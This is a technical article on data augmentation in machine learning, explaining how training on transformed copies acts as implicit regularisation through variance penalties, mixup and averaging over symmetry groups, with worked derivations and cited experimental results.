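# Data augmentation as implicit regularisation: how it improves generalisation and robustness, and when it fails

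## What data augmentation is and what objective it trains

Data augmentation is a technique in machine learning in which a model trains on randomly transformed copies of its examples, usually with the original labels. A program that learns to read handwritten digits, for instance, may train on digits shifted by a few pixels or tilted by a few degrees. Researchers were deforming digit images in this way in the 1990s. The practice is now standard in image recognition and common in speech and text. It often raises accuracy on new data by a wide margin, and the usual explanation is that it acts as a regulariser, something that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training data. (In Bayesian statistics the same name belongs to an unrelated method that introduces auxiliary variables.)

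### Learning from a sample

In supervised learning a program receives $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and a loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly a prediction misses the label. The aim is a low average loss over the whole distribution $P$ that the examples come from. This average is the expected risk. Nobody knows $P$, so training minimises the average over the sample instead, the empirical risk:

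$$R_n(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

A model overfits when it matches peculiarities of the sample that do not recur in new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on new data from the same distribution and its error on the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how wide this gap can get by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. A network can therefore fit its training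 data perfectly whether or not it has learned anything that applies to new data, so something other than the fit must explain the difference in test accuracy.

Statisticians divide the error on new data further into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if one averaged the model's predictions over many training sets, and variance is the error that comes from dependence on the particular training set. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, and a wiggly curve through every noisy point has high variance. Robustness is a separate property, meaning that accuracy holds up when test inputs are corrupted, shifted or adversarially changed, so that they no longer follow the training distribution. A model can have a small generalisation gap and still fail on blurred photographs.

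### Transformations

Augmentation replaces a training example $(x, y)$ with $(Tx, y)$, where $T$ is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution that the designer chooses. $T$ may crop an image to a random window, flip it left to right with probability one half, add random noise to the pixels, or mask a random square with grey. Mixup, another common method, fits this notation less well because it combines two examples and changes the label. It takes a weighted average of two inputs, with random weights, and averages their labels with the same weights.

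Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can chain and undo without leaving the set. Applying them to a photograph of a cat gives four pictures, which make up the photograph's orbit, meaning all the inputs that the group can produce from it. A classifier that gives the same output on all four is invariant to these rotations. A model that draws the cat's outline should instead be equivariant, which means that its output changes in a fixed way that corresponds to the change in the input. When the photograph turns by 90 degrees, the outline should turn by 90 degrees too. Ordinary convolutional networks are approximately equivariant to shifts but not to rotations.

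Rotating a photograph of a cat by 90 degrees also preserves the label, because the photograph still shows a cat, but cropping it to show only the sofa does not. Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task as well as the picture. If the label recorded which way up the photograph was, rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees would make the label wrong. Crops and masks have no orbits in the strict sense, because no transformation in the set undoes them.

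### From the training loop to the augmented risk

Almost all neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out the augmented version for groups of transformations, and the same steps work for any $T$:

1. Pick a minibatch $S$, a random handful of $B$ of the $n$ examples.
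2. For each example $i$ in the minibatch, draw a fresh transformation $T_i$ and compute $T_i x_i$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each transformed example and average:
$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(T_i x_i), y_i).$$
4. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and return to step 1.

To find what this loop minimises, hold $\theta$ fixed and average $g$ over the two random choices. For a given example, the average over transformations is $\mathbb{E}_T[\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(Tx_i), y_i)]$. One can pull the gradient outside the expectation (immediately if there are finitely many transformations, and under mild smoothness conditions otherwise), which leaves the gradient of the example's average loss. Every example is equally likely to enter the minibatch, so averaging over step 1 gives the mean over all $n$:

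$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \nabla_\theta\, R_{\text{aug}}(\theta), \qquad R_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f_\theta(T x_i), y_i)\big].$$

This quantity is the augmented risk, $R_{\text{aug}}$. Each update uses an unbiased estimate of its gradient, so the loop is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on $R_{\text{aug}}$, although the program never computes $R_{\text{aug}}$.

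The augmented risk can rank models differently from the empirical risk. Suppose $T$ flips an image with probability one half, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label, and a model gives "cat" 0.9 on the photograph and 0.5 on its mirror image. The empirical risk includes only the loss on the original photograph, 0.105. The augmented risk averages the two losses, 0.105 and 0.693, which gives 0.399. A second model that gives 0.7 to both versions has a higher empirical risk, 0.357, but a lower augmented risk, also 0.357. Its augmented risk is lower because, as Botev, Bauer and De (2022) point out in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, the objective averages losses rather than predictions, so the model has to predict the label from each transformed version separately. Averaging the two probabilities first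 would give both models 0.7 and therefore the same loss.

Augmentation could help by changing the objective or by adding randomness to the updates. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, separated the two effects by drawing several transformations of each image per step and averaging over them, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their network scored 61.4% without augmentation, 74.1% with the usual single draw and 74.3% with sixteen. The gain remained, and grew slightly, when they reduced the noise, so it came from the changed objective. They call this change the "bias" that augmentation introduces. The term is consistent with the derivation above, because the gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of $R_n$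 but an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $R_{\text{aug}}$. They also conclude that the noise does slight harm, but this is less certain, because Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, attribute part of the benefit to the noise.

Augmentation is only loosely a way to get more data, though people often describe it that way. A thousand photographs with a hundred transformed copies each are not a hundred thousand independent examples. All the copies of one cat photograph show the same cat, sofa and lighting, and if somebody mislabelled the original, every copy has the wrong label. Hernández-García and König (2018) favour the comparison with extra data in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, but they concede that the copies are not independent, so one cannot simply put a larger $n$ into the standard guarantees on generalisation.

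### The vicinity of an example

There is an older way to see the augmented risk, and it makes plainer what the designer is assuming. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), start from the expected risk and ask what to put in place of the unknown $P$. Empirical risk minimisation puts in a spike of probability at each training example and nothing anywhere else. As an estimate of where photographs of cats lie in the space of all images, that is very crude. Their proposal spreads each spike over a neighbourhood, or vicinity, with a distribution $P_{x_i}$ around each input, and minimises

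$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

If $P_{x_i}$ is the distribution of $Tx_i$, this is exactly the augmented risk. Chapelle and colleagues note that shifting and rotating the characters in a text-recognition training set amounts, in the limit, to using a vicinity stretched along the directions that should not matter. If the vicinity is a round Gaussian and the model is linear with squared loss, the result is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights. Mixup also fits if the vicinity covers labels as well as inputs, which the general form of the principle allows.

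On this view, how well the trained model generalises depends on the range of functions it can express and the quality of the estimate of $P$. With a good enough estimate, even an unrestricted class of functions can give a good solution. Choosing an augmentation therefore means guessing where unseen examples lie, and a bad guess gives a bad objective however well the training goes. In one of the first experiments, on a breast cancer dataset with ten training examples, a linear classifier with Gaussian vicinities, each as wide as the local spacing of the data, had an error rate of 9.6%, against 11.1% for a well-tuned support vector machine, a standard linear method of the time. With eighty examples, the error rates were 3.7% and 4.0%. The improvement was larger with ten examples, when the gaps between them were wider.

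### Fresh draws and fixed copies

Step 2 of the loop draws a new transformation every time an example comes up, which is called online augmentation. Offline augmentation instead makes $K$ transformed copies of each example before training and stores them. The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) notes that offline augmentation saves computation because every model variant can use the same copies. However, *PRIME* (2021), a study of augmentations against image corruptions, points out that the stored copies take up too much memory when the dataset is very large.

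Fixed copies and fresh draws also train different objectives. Fixed copies replace the expectation over $T$ with an average over $K$ particular draws. For left–right flips nothing is lost, because the original and its mirror image are the only possible versions. For richer transformations, an average over a small $K$ can approximate the expectation poorly. Geiping and colleagues tested this with a strong scheme that draws from fourteen kinds of distortion and adds flips and crops. When they replaced each training image with a single fixed distorted version, accuracy on ordinary test images fell. A handful of fixed versions per image recovered most of the gain that fresh draws give.

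The difference can be larger when the augmentation is noise. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) analysed linear regression with Gaussian noise added to the inputs. Noise drawn afresh at each step is independent of the current weights, which depend only on noise from earlier steps. The terms that are linear in the noise therefore average to zero, while the squared term remains and shrinks the weights towards zero, as in ridge regression. With fixed noise, the linear terms don't cancel in this way, because the weights come to depend on the noise. In Hagiwara's experiments, fresh and fixed noise had similar effects when the model had fewer parameters than training examples, but an overparameterised model, with more parameters than examples, fitted the fixed noise.

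### Explicit or implicit?

Regularisation is, loosely, any change to a learning procedure that reduces overfitting. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to the training problem. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is the standard example. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the data or the training procedure, with no penalty in the objective. Augmentation is implicit by these definitions because the model trains on transformed images with an ordinary loss.

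Researchers disagree about whether augmentation is implicit or explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues list it as explicit, alongside weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They don't define the term, but all three can be turned on and off, as they are in their experiments. Hernández-García and König call a technique explicit only if its sole purpose is to constrain a model's effective capacity, roughly the range of functions it can end up fitting, and they argue that augmentation doesn't change that capacity. (They also found that augmentation alone mostly did as well as or better than augmentation combined with weight decay and dropout, which is a separate argument.) Botev and colleagues apply the distinction within augmentation. In their account, averaging losses over transformed copies encourages invariance implicitly, while averaging the predictions,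 or penalising differences between them, does so explicitly.

Whether augmentation counts as explicit regularisation is partly a question of vocabulary, but the answer affects what one concludes from the evidence. Zhang and colleagues hold that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes, a network scored 59.80% with no regularisers, 67.18% with weight decay alone, and 72.95% with augmentation alone. Excluding augmentation from the explicit regularisers therefore removes the most effective one from the group.

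Hernández-García and König acknowledge that weight decay is approximately equivalent to training on noisy inputs when the noise is small and the loss is squared error. This is a problem for their capacity criterion, under which the same effect would be explicit when someone writes the penalty and implicit when someone adds the noise. The distinction describes how a preference enters training, but not what the preference is or how strong it is. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) uses a more informative phrase, "data-dependent regularization", because for common losses the extra term depends on the training inputs and their transformations, but not on the labels.

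### The usual explanation

In the common account, augmentation regularises a model by encouraging invariance. Training on transformed copies replaces the empirical risk with the augmented risk, which favours models whose outputs change little when $T$ acts on the input. This preference rules out many functions that would fit the sample by accident, which lowers variance, and it adds little bias if $T$ preserves the label. The generalisation gap therefore shrinks, and the model is also more robust when test inputs vary in the ways that $T$ imitates. Attributing these gains to invariance is a strong claim that can be tested. As Geiping and colleagues observe, if invariance were the whole benefit, a network built to be exactly invariant should do just as well without augmentation.

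## How random transformations add a penalty to the loss

When the transformations are small, the augmented risk is approximately the empirical risk plus an implicit penalty. The penalty is largest for models whose output varies between transformed copies of the same example. A short Taylor expansion shows where the penalty comes from and when the approximation holds.

### Noise on the inputs

The simplest transformation adds random noise to the input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out its effect on the loss. (Tikhonov regularisation penalises the size of a function's derivatives.) Take a model with a single output $f(x)$ and squared loss, and let $Tx = x + \xi$, where each coordinate of $\xi$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise,

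$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H(x)\,\xi.$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $\xi$ average to zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\xi\xi^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

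The first term is the original loss and the second penalises a steep function. The third term, which multiplies the error on the example by the total curvature of the function, is harder to interpret. It can be negative, and nothing stops a model from driving it towards minus infinity. The noisy loss itself is an average of squares and cannot fall below zero, so this problem comes from cutting the expansion short. (Bishop prints the third term at half this size, apparently a slip, but it does not affect his argument.)

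Bishop shows that the third term can be neglected at the minimum under certain conditions. With unlimited data, one can average over all the labels that occur at a given $x$, which replaces $y$ in the third term with the mean label $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. If the model is also flexible enough and the noise is small, the best $f(x)$ differs from that mean by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so the third term is of order $\sigma^4$. Errors on individual examples may be large, as long as they average out. Away from the minimum, for example early in training, the term may still matter.

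A real training set usually has only one label for each input, so the labels for an input can't be averaged. The third term is then negligible only if the model fits each label almost exactly, as large networks often do, or if the function has little curvature near the training points.

Bishop derives a similar penalty for classification with two classes. In terms of the logit $a$, the score that a classifier converts into a probability $p$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so the penalty falls mainly on examples near the decision boundary. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) applies the same expansion to a network with many logits and obtains the same two kinds of term, one from first derivatives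 and one from second derivatives.

If noise and a penalty have the same effect, one could skip the noise and minimise the penalised loss directly. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) recommended explicit regularisation over noise for most practical applications, but practitioners have mostly chosen noise.

### Linear models and the direction of the noise

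For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and the curvature is zero. The expansion then has no error:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w^\top(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (w^\top x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|w\|^2.$$

This is ridge regression again, and the noise variance sets the strength of the penalty, as *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) also notes. The noise can be large and need not be Gaussian, as long as it has mean zero, equal variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates.

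If the noise has some other covariance matrix $C$, the penalty becomes $w^\top C w$. This $C$ is the augmentation covariance, which records how far, and in which directions, the transformations move an example. A small example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose there is one training point, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 1$. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit it perfectly. Without augmentation, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest norm, $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Now jitter only the second coordinate, with variance 1. The augmented risk is

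$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + w_2^2,$$

and its only minimum is at $w = (1, 0)$. The model has stopped using the second coordinate. Noise of variance 1 on both coordinates would instead give $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which is smaller but treats the coordinates equally.

Whether $(1,0)$ is an improvement depends on which coordinate determines the label. On a new input $(2,0)$, the augmented model predicts 2 and the minimum-norm model predicts 1. If the label equals the first coordinate, the correct answer is 2, so the augmented model is right. If the label equals the second coordinate, the correct answer is 0, so the augmented model has twice the error of the minimum-norm model. Both models fit the training point perfectly, so comparing their training errors would not reveal the problem. Reducing the noise does not help either, because any positive variance on the second coordinate leads to the same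 minimum.

### Averaged features and the variance penalty

Rotations, crops and blurs are not additive noise, and their average is usually not the original image. Dao and colleagues extend the argument to such transformations for a model $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed map from inputs to features and training adjusts only $w$. They expand the loss around the average features of all the transformed copies of an example,

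$$\psi(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_T[\phi(Tx_i)].$$

Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the first-order term disappears. To first order, the model trains on the averaged features:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(w) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(w^\top\psi(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The second-order approximation adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output across the copies:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(w) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell\big(w^\top\psi(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \tfrac12\,\ell''\big(w^\top\psi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_T\big(w^\top\phi(Tx_i)\big)\Big].$$

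Here $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared loss, $\ell'' = 2$ and the formula is exact for transformations of any size, because the mean squared distance of the predictions from $y$ equals the squared distance of their mean from $y$ plus their variance.

For the log loss the formula is approximate, but it can be accurate even when the copies differ noticeably. The earlier classifier that gives "cat" 0.9 on a photograph and 0.5 on its mirror image is an example. If there are only two classes, its logits are 2.20 and 0, with mean 1.10 and variance 1.21. The mean logit corresponds to a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.288. The variance penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1875 \times 1.21 = 0.113$, so the formula gives a total of 0.401, close to the true value of 0.399. The classifier that gives 0.7 on both versions has no variance, so its loss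 stays at 0.357. The first classifier has the lower loss at the mean logit, but the variance penalty makes its total loss higher.

Augmentation therefore replaces each example's features in such a model with an average that varies less under the transformation, and it penalises weights that respond to the remaining variation. Dao and colleagues prove that if $\ell''$ always lies between two positive constants, this penalty lies between two ridge penalties, whose strengths depend on how widely the copies' features spread. For the logistic loss, $\ell''$ has no positive lower bound because it approaches zero as predictions become confident, so the penalty can almost disappear.

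They checked the approximations on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, random crops and blur. The second-order objective matched the true one more closely than the first-order objective did. On MNIST, a model trained with both effects disagreed with the truly augmented model on test predictions six to nine times less than a model trained with the variance penalty alone. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, averaging the features without the penalty gave nearly the same model as no augmentation. They suggest that the variance penalty may be the dominant effect in networks that learn their own features. (The averaged features also provide a quick way to compare candidate transformations before training.)

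### Small rotations and shifts

The variance penalty has a simple form when a single number $\alpha$, such as the angle of a rotation, controls the transformation. Write $s(\alpha, x)$ for the image $x$ rotated by $\alpha$, with $s(0,x) = x$. The rotated images trace a curve through the space of all images, and the direction of that curve at the original is the tangent vector $t = \partial s/\partial\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$. For small angles, $f(s(\alpha,x)) \approx f(x) + \alpha\,\nabla f(x)^\top t$. If the random angle has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the output is approximately

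$$\tau^2\,\big(\nabla f(x)^\top t\big)^2.$$

Gaussian noise penalises the gradient in every direction, but small rotations penalise it only along $t$. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 independent directions, so the model can still respond strongly to changes in the other 255, some of which distinguish a 3 from an 8. As with noise, there is also a leftover term that multiplies the error by a second derivative, here taken along the curve.

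Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, proposed adding this kind of penalty directly, a few years before Bishop's result. To estimate $t$, they rotate an image by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. Their algorithm, tangent propagation, passes $t$ through the network alongside the image and penalises the resulting change in the output. If the output's derivative is zero for horizontal and vertical shifts, it is also zero for small diagonal shifts, so a few tangent vectors cover many combinations of small transformations.

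They compared the method with training on distorted copies in a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Tangent propagation gave stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training set, while training on distorted copies took 8,000. They attribute the difference partly to the copies' similarity to the originals, which slows learning. They also point out that the only way to strengthen the regularisation with distorted copies is to distort them more, and the correct answer may only be invariant to small distortions. For example, a 6 becomes a 9 if it is rotated far enough. With tangent propagation, one can instead increase the weight of the penalty and keep the range of the transformation fixed.

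### Mixup

Zhang and Cisse (2017) introduced *mixup*, which moves an example further than noise or a small rotation does. It combines two examples, with weight $\lambda$ on the first and $1-\lambda$ on the second. Usually $\lambda$ is drawn from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when $\alpha = 1$.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show that mixup is exactly equivalent to two steps. The first pulls every input and label towards its average over the training set. The second adds zero-mean noise to both, and the input noise is correlated with the label noise. When $\lambda$ is uniform, the first step moves each input and label a quarter of the way to the average. With ten equally common classes, the label for the true class falls from 1 to 0.775 and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.025. This is label smoothing,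 which makes predictions less confident.

A second-order expansion of the noise then gives further penalties. One resembles the gradient penalty from ordinary noise, but it pulls the gradient towards a slope that reflects how labels vary with inputs in the data, rather than towards zero. Mixup therefore favours a function that changes between examples at the same rate as the labels, even if that rate is high.

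Mixup has no effect on linear least squares with an intercept, as Carratino and colleagues prove, whereas Gaussian noise turns the same problem into ridge regression. The error of a linear model on a mixed point is the same mixture of its errors on the two original points, $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_j$. Averaging the square of this error over all pairs gives a multiple of the ordinary squared error plus a multiple of the squared mean error, and ordinary least squares minimises both. Mixup does change the result if the objective already contains a ridge penalty. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that mixup then shrinks the data relative to the penalty.

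*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives simpler penalties by first removing the mixed labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is linear in the label, so a label that is 70% cat and 30% dog gives the same average loss as using the label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Mixup then amounts to keeping each original label and moving the input part of the way towards another random example, a third of the way on average when $\lambda$ is uniform. Expanding the loss around the original input gives three penalties. The first comes from the average movement towards the centre of the data. The other two are gradient and curvature terms like those for noise, with the spread of the dataset in place of $\sigma^2 I$.

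For linear predictors they simplify this to a multiple of $w^\top\hat\Sigma w$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. Taken literally, that penalty would shrink the weights in linear least squares, which contradicts the exact result above. The multiplier is the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$ under their reweighted distribution of $\lambda$, and this average is infinite for $\alpha \le 1$, a range that includes common settings. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which directions mixup penalises than for estimating how strongly it penalises them.

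The evidence for the expansions themselves is reasonably good. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with their approximate objective and got training and test curves close to those of mixup, although they had to leave out the curvature term because it made training unstable. They also tested the shrinking step. If a mixup model has learned from inputs that lie closer to the average, it should do better when test inputs are shrunk in the same way and its outputs are rescaled to match. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.5$, this raised accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80%. The gain is small, but the same change made models trained without mixup worse, which is expected if the correction is specific to mixup.

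These penalties describe the objective but not how training proceeds. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes later theoretical work in which mixup helps a network fit clean features early in training, but the network then overfits the noise that mixup adds to the labels.

### Making the penalty explicit

If the variance penalty accounts for much of augmentation's benefit, removing it should hurt performance and strengthening it should help. Experiments by Botev and colleagues amount to tests of both predictions. At each step, they drew 16 transformed copies of each image on CIFAR-100 and 8 on ImageNet, then averaged the losses, the predicted probabilities or the logits over the copies. Averaging the losses is ordinary augmentation. Averaging the logits keeps the first part of the decomposition but removes the variance penalty, because the loss then depends only on the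 mean logits.

They also added an explicit penalty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on two copies of the same image. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To second order, the penalty is twice the variance term that augmentation already contributes, so adding it with a weight of one triples the total. It also does what tangent propagation was meant to do, since it strengthens the preference for invariance without using larger distortions. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

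| Averaged over copies | CIFAR-100, no penalty | CIFAR-100, penalty | ImageNet, no penalty | ImageNet, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Probabilities | 72.5 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Logits | 64.3 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 |

Averaging the logits lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on each dataset, and adding the explicit penalty reversed the whole drop. Averaging the losses still gave higher accuracy when models trained on averaged predictions also averaged their predictions at test time. The extra gain for ordinary augmentation was about one point or less, and the ImageNet results come from single runs. Accuracy changed little over a wide range of penalty weights and fell when the weight was very large.

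*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that, under squared loss, a model trained with augmentation converged to the same optimum as a model with the invariance built in, but needed much more computation. The exact decomposition for squared loss explains why the optima can match. Replacing a model with its average over a group of transformations leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the variance to zero, so the averaged model, if available, is always at least as good as the original.

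Training does not always stay near such a solution. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) combined augmentation with a separate regularisation term and measured how far small convolutional networks drifted from the set of equivariant networks during training on MNIST. With a regularisation constant of 1, the augmented network stayed close to that set, but the network without augmentation drifted considerably. With a constant of 0.0001, the augmented network drifted too.

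### Where the expansion fails

The derivative penalty depends only on the function at the training point, whereas augmentation evaluates the function at the transformed inputs. The two agree when the function is nearly straight over the distance between them. Take $f(x) = \sin(kx)$, a training point at $x = 0$ with label 0, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty formula gives a loss of $k^2\sigma^2$, and the true average is $\tfrac12(1 - e^{-2k^2\sigma^2})$. When $k\sigma = 0.1$, the values are 0.0100 and 0.0099. When $k\sigma = 2$, they are 4 and 0.50. Whether the noise is small enough for the formula to be accurate therefore depends on how quickly the function bends.

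The formula can also underestimate the penalty. If the training point is at the crest of the wave, with label 1, the gradient and the error are both zero there, so the formula gives no penalty, but the true loss at $k\sigma = 2$ is 1.23. A flexible network could avoid a derivative penalty by being flat exactly at each training point and bending just beyond it. Training on real transformed copies rules that out, at least over the range the copies cover.

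This may be why tangent propagation did badly when Dao and colleagues applied it to LeNet with rotations. They tried their second-order approximation at various layers. At the first layer, where it reduces to tangent propagation, the accuracy was sometimes no better than without augmentation. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a pen stroke ten pixels from the centre by about 2.6 pixels, roughly the width of the stroke, so a straight-line approximation in pixel space is poor. The approximation worked better at later layers. In one case it reduced computation by 30% and kept 92% of the accuracy gain from augmentation.

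The variance formula applies even when the transformation is not small in pixel space, so it can handle a left–right flip, which has no small version. For the log loss, however, it is accurate only when the predictions are fairly close together. If a classifier gives the true class a logit of 10 on a photograph and −10 on its mirror image, the formula gives a loss of 13.2, but the true average loss is 5.0.

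When no expansion is accurate, the penalty may still be measurable. Implicit regularisation makes the weight updates deviate from the gradient of the plain loss, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and Hooker, 2026) estimates the penalty that would account for the deviation. The method recovered the known quadratic penalty that results from stopping gradient descent early, and was also used to estimate the effect of dropout in deep networks.

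## How averaging over a symmetry reduces variance

The penalty on varying outputs appears whether or not the data have any symmetry. When they do, augmentation also makes the training loss a less noisy estimate of the expected risk. Chen and colleagues prove this for groups of transformations by splitting the variance of the loss into two parts, one of which augmentation removes.

### Averaging over an orbit

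Let $T$ be drawn uniformly from a group, such as the four rotations, and let $f$ be any function of an example. The orbit average of $f$ is $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_T[f(Tx)]$. The key assumption is that $TX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $T$ in the group, with the labels unchanged. This is stronger than preserving the label, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when it is upside down, but the assumption also requires upside-down photographs to be as common as upright ones. Left–right flips come closer to satisfying this assumption.

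Under this assumption, someone who knows only which orbit $X$ lies in should consider every point of the orbit equally likely. The orbit average is therefore the conditional expectation of $f(X)$ given the orbit. It follows that $\bar f(X)$ has the same mean as $f(X)$, and the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_T\,f(TX)\big].$$

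The last term is the variance within orbits, which averaging removes. It cannot be negative, so averaging never increases the variance.

Let $X$ be a standard normal variable, let the group send $x$ to $x$ or $-x$, and let $f(x) = x + x^2$. The variance of $f(X)$ is 3, with 1 from $x$ and 2 from $x^2$. Averaging $f(x)$ and $f(-x)$ leaves $x^2$, which has the same mean, 1, but a variance of 2. The mean of $n$ such values has variance $2/n$ instead of $3/n$, the same reduction as using a sample 50% larger. If each example gets $K$ random signs instead of both signs, the variance per example is $2 + 1/K$, so a single random flip, fixed in advance, leaves it at 3.

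### From the loss to the trained model

Now let $f$ be the loss of one fixed model, $\ell_\theta(X)$, where $X$ includes the label. The empirical risk and the augmented risk have the same expected value, but the augmented risk varies less from one training set to another. This does not show that the trained model is better, because training chooses $\theta$ after seeing the data.

One way to close the gap is to look at gradients. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters with the lowest expected risk, and let $V$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected risk there. If the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows, standard theory says that the error in the estimated parameters is approximately normal, with covariance $\Sigma_0/n$, where $\Sigma_0 = V^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\nabla\ell_{\theta_0}(X)]\,V^{-1}$. Applying the variance decomposition to the gradient, Chen and colleagues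 show that augmentation changes this to

$$\Sigma_{\text{aug}} = \Sigma_0 - V^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Cov}_T\,\nabla\ell_{\theta_0}(TX)\big]\,V^{-1}.$$

Augmentation reduces variance substantially when the gradient differs a lot between transformed copies of the same example. If the model is invariant for every parameter value near $\theta_0$, the gradient is the same on all the copies and augmentation doesn't reduce variance.

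In one simulation, augmentation halved the mean squared error of estimating the mean of a 100-dimensional normal vector whose distribution does not change when the order of its coordinates is reversed. For a small two-layer network with squared activations and circularly shifted inputs, a rough measure of the efficiency gain grew like half the input dimension. In regression, however, all augmented copies of an example have the same label error. The gradient is that error multiplied by the derivative of the prediction, and augmentation averages only the derivative.

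The other way is to bound the error for all values of $\theta$ at once. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can follow random signs $\varepsilon_i = \pm 1$:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_\theta\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\,\ell_\theta(X_i)\Big|.$$

Augmentation replaces $\ell_\theta$ with its orbit average. This cannot increase the complexity $\mathcal{R}_n$, because the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, and by symmetry a transformed sample has the same distribution as the original. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected risk of the trained model exceeds the lowest available by at most $2\mathcal{R}_n + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is weaker evidence than the formula for $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$, because a smaller bound on the error does not prove that the error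 itself is smaller.

### A bound for randomised predictors

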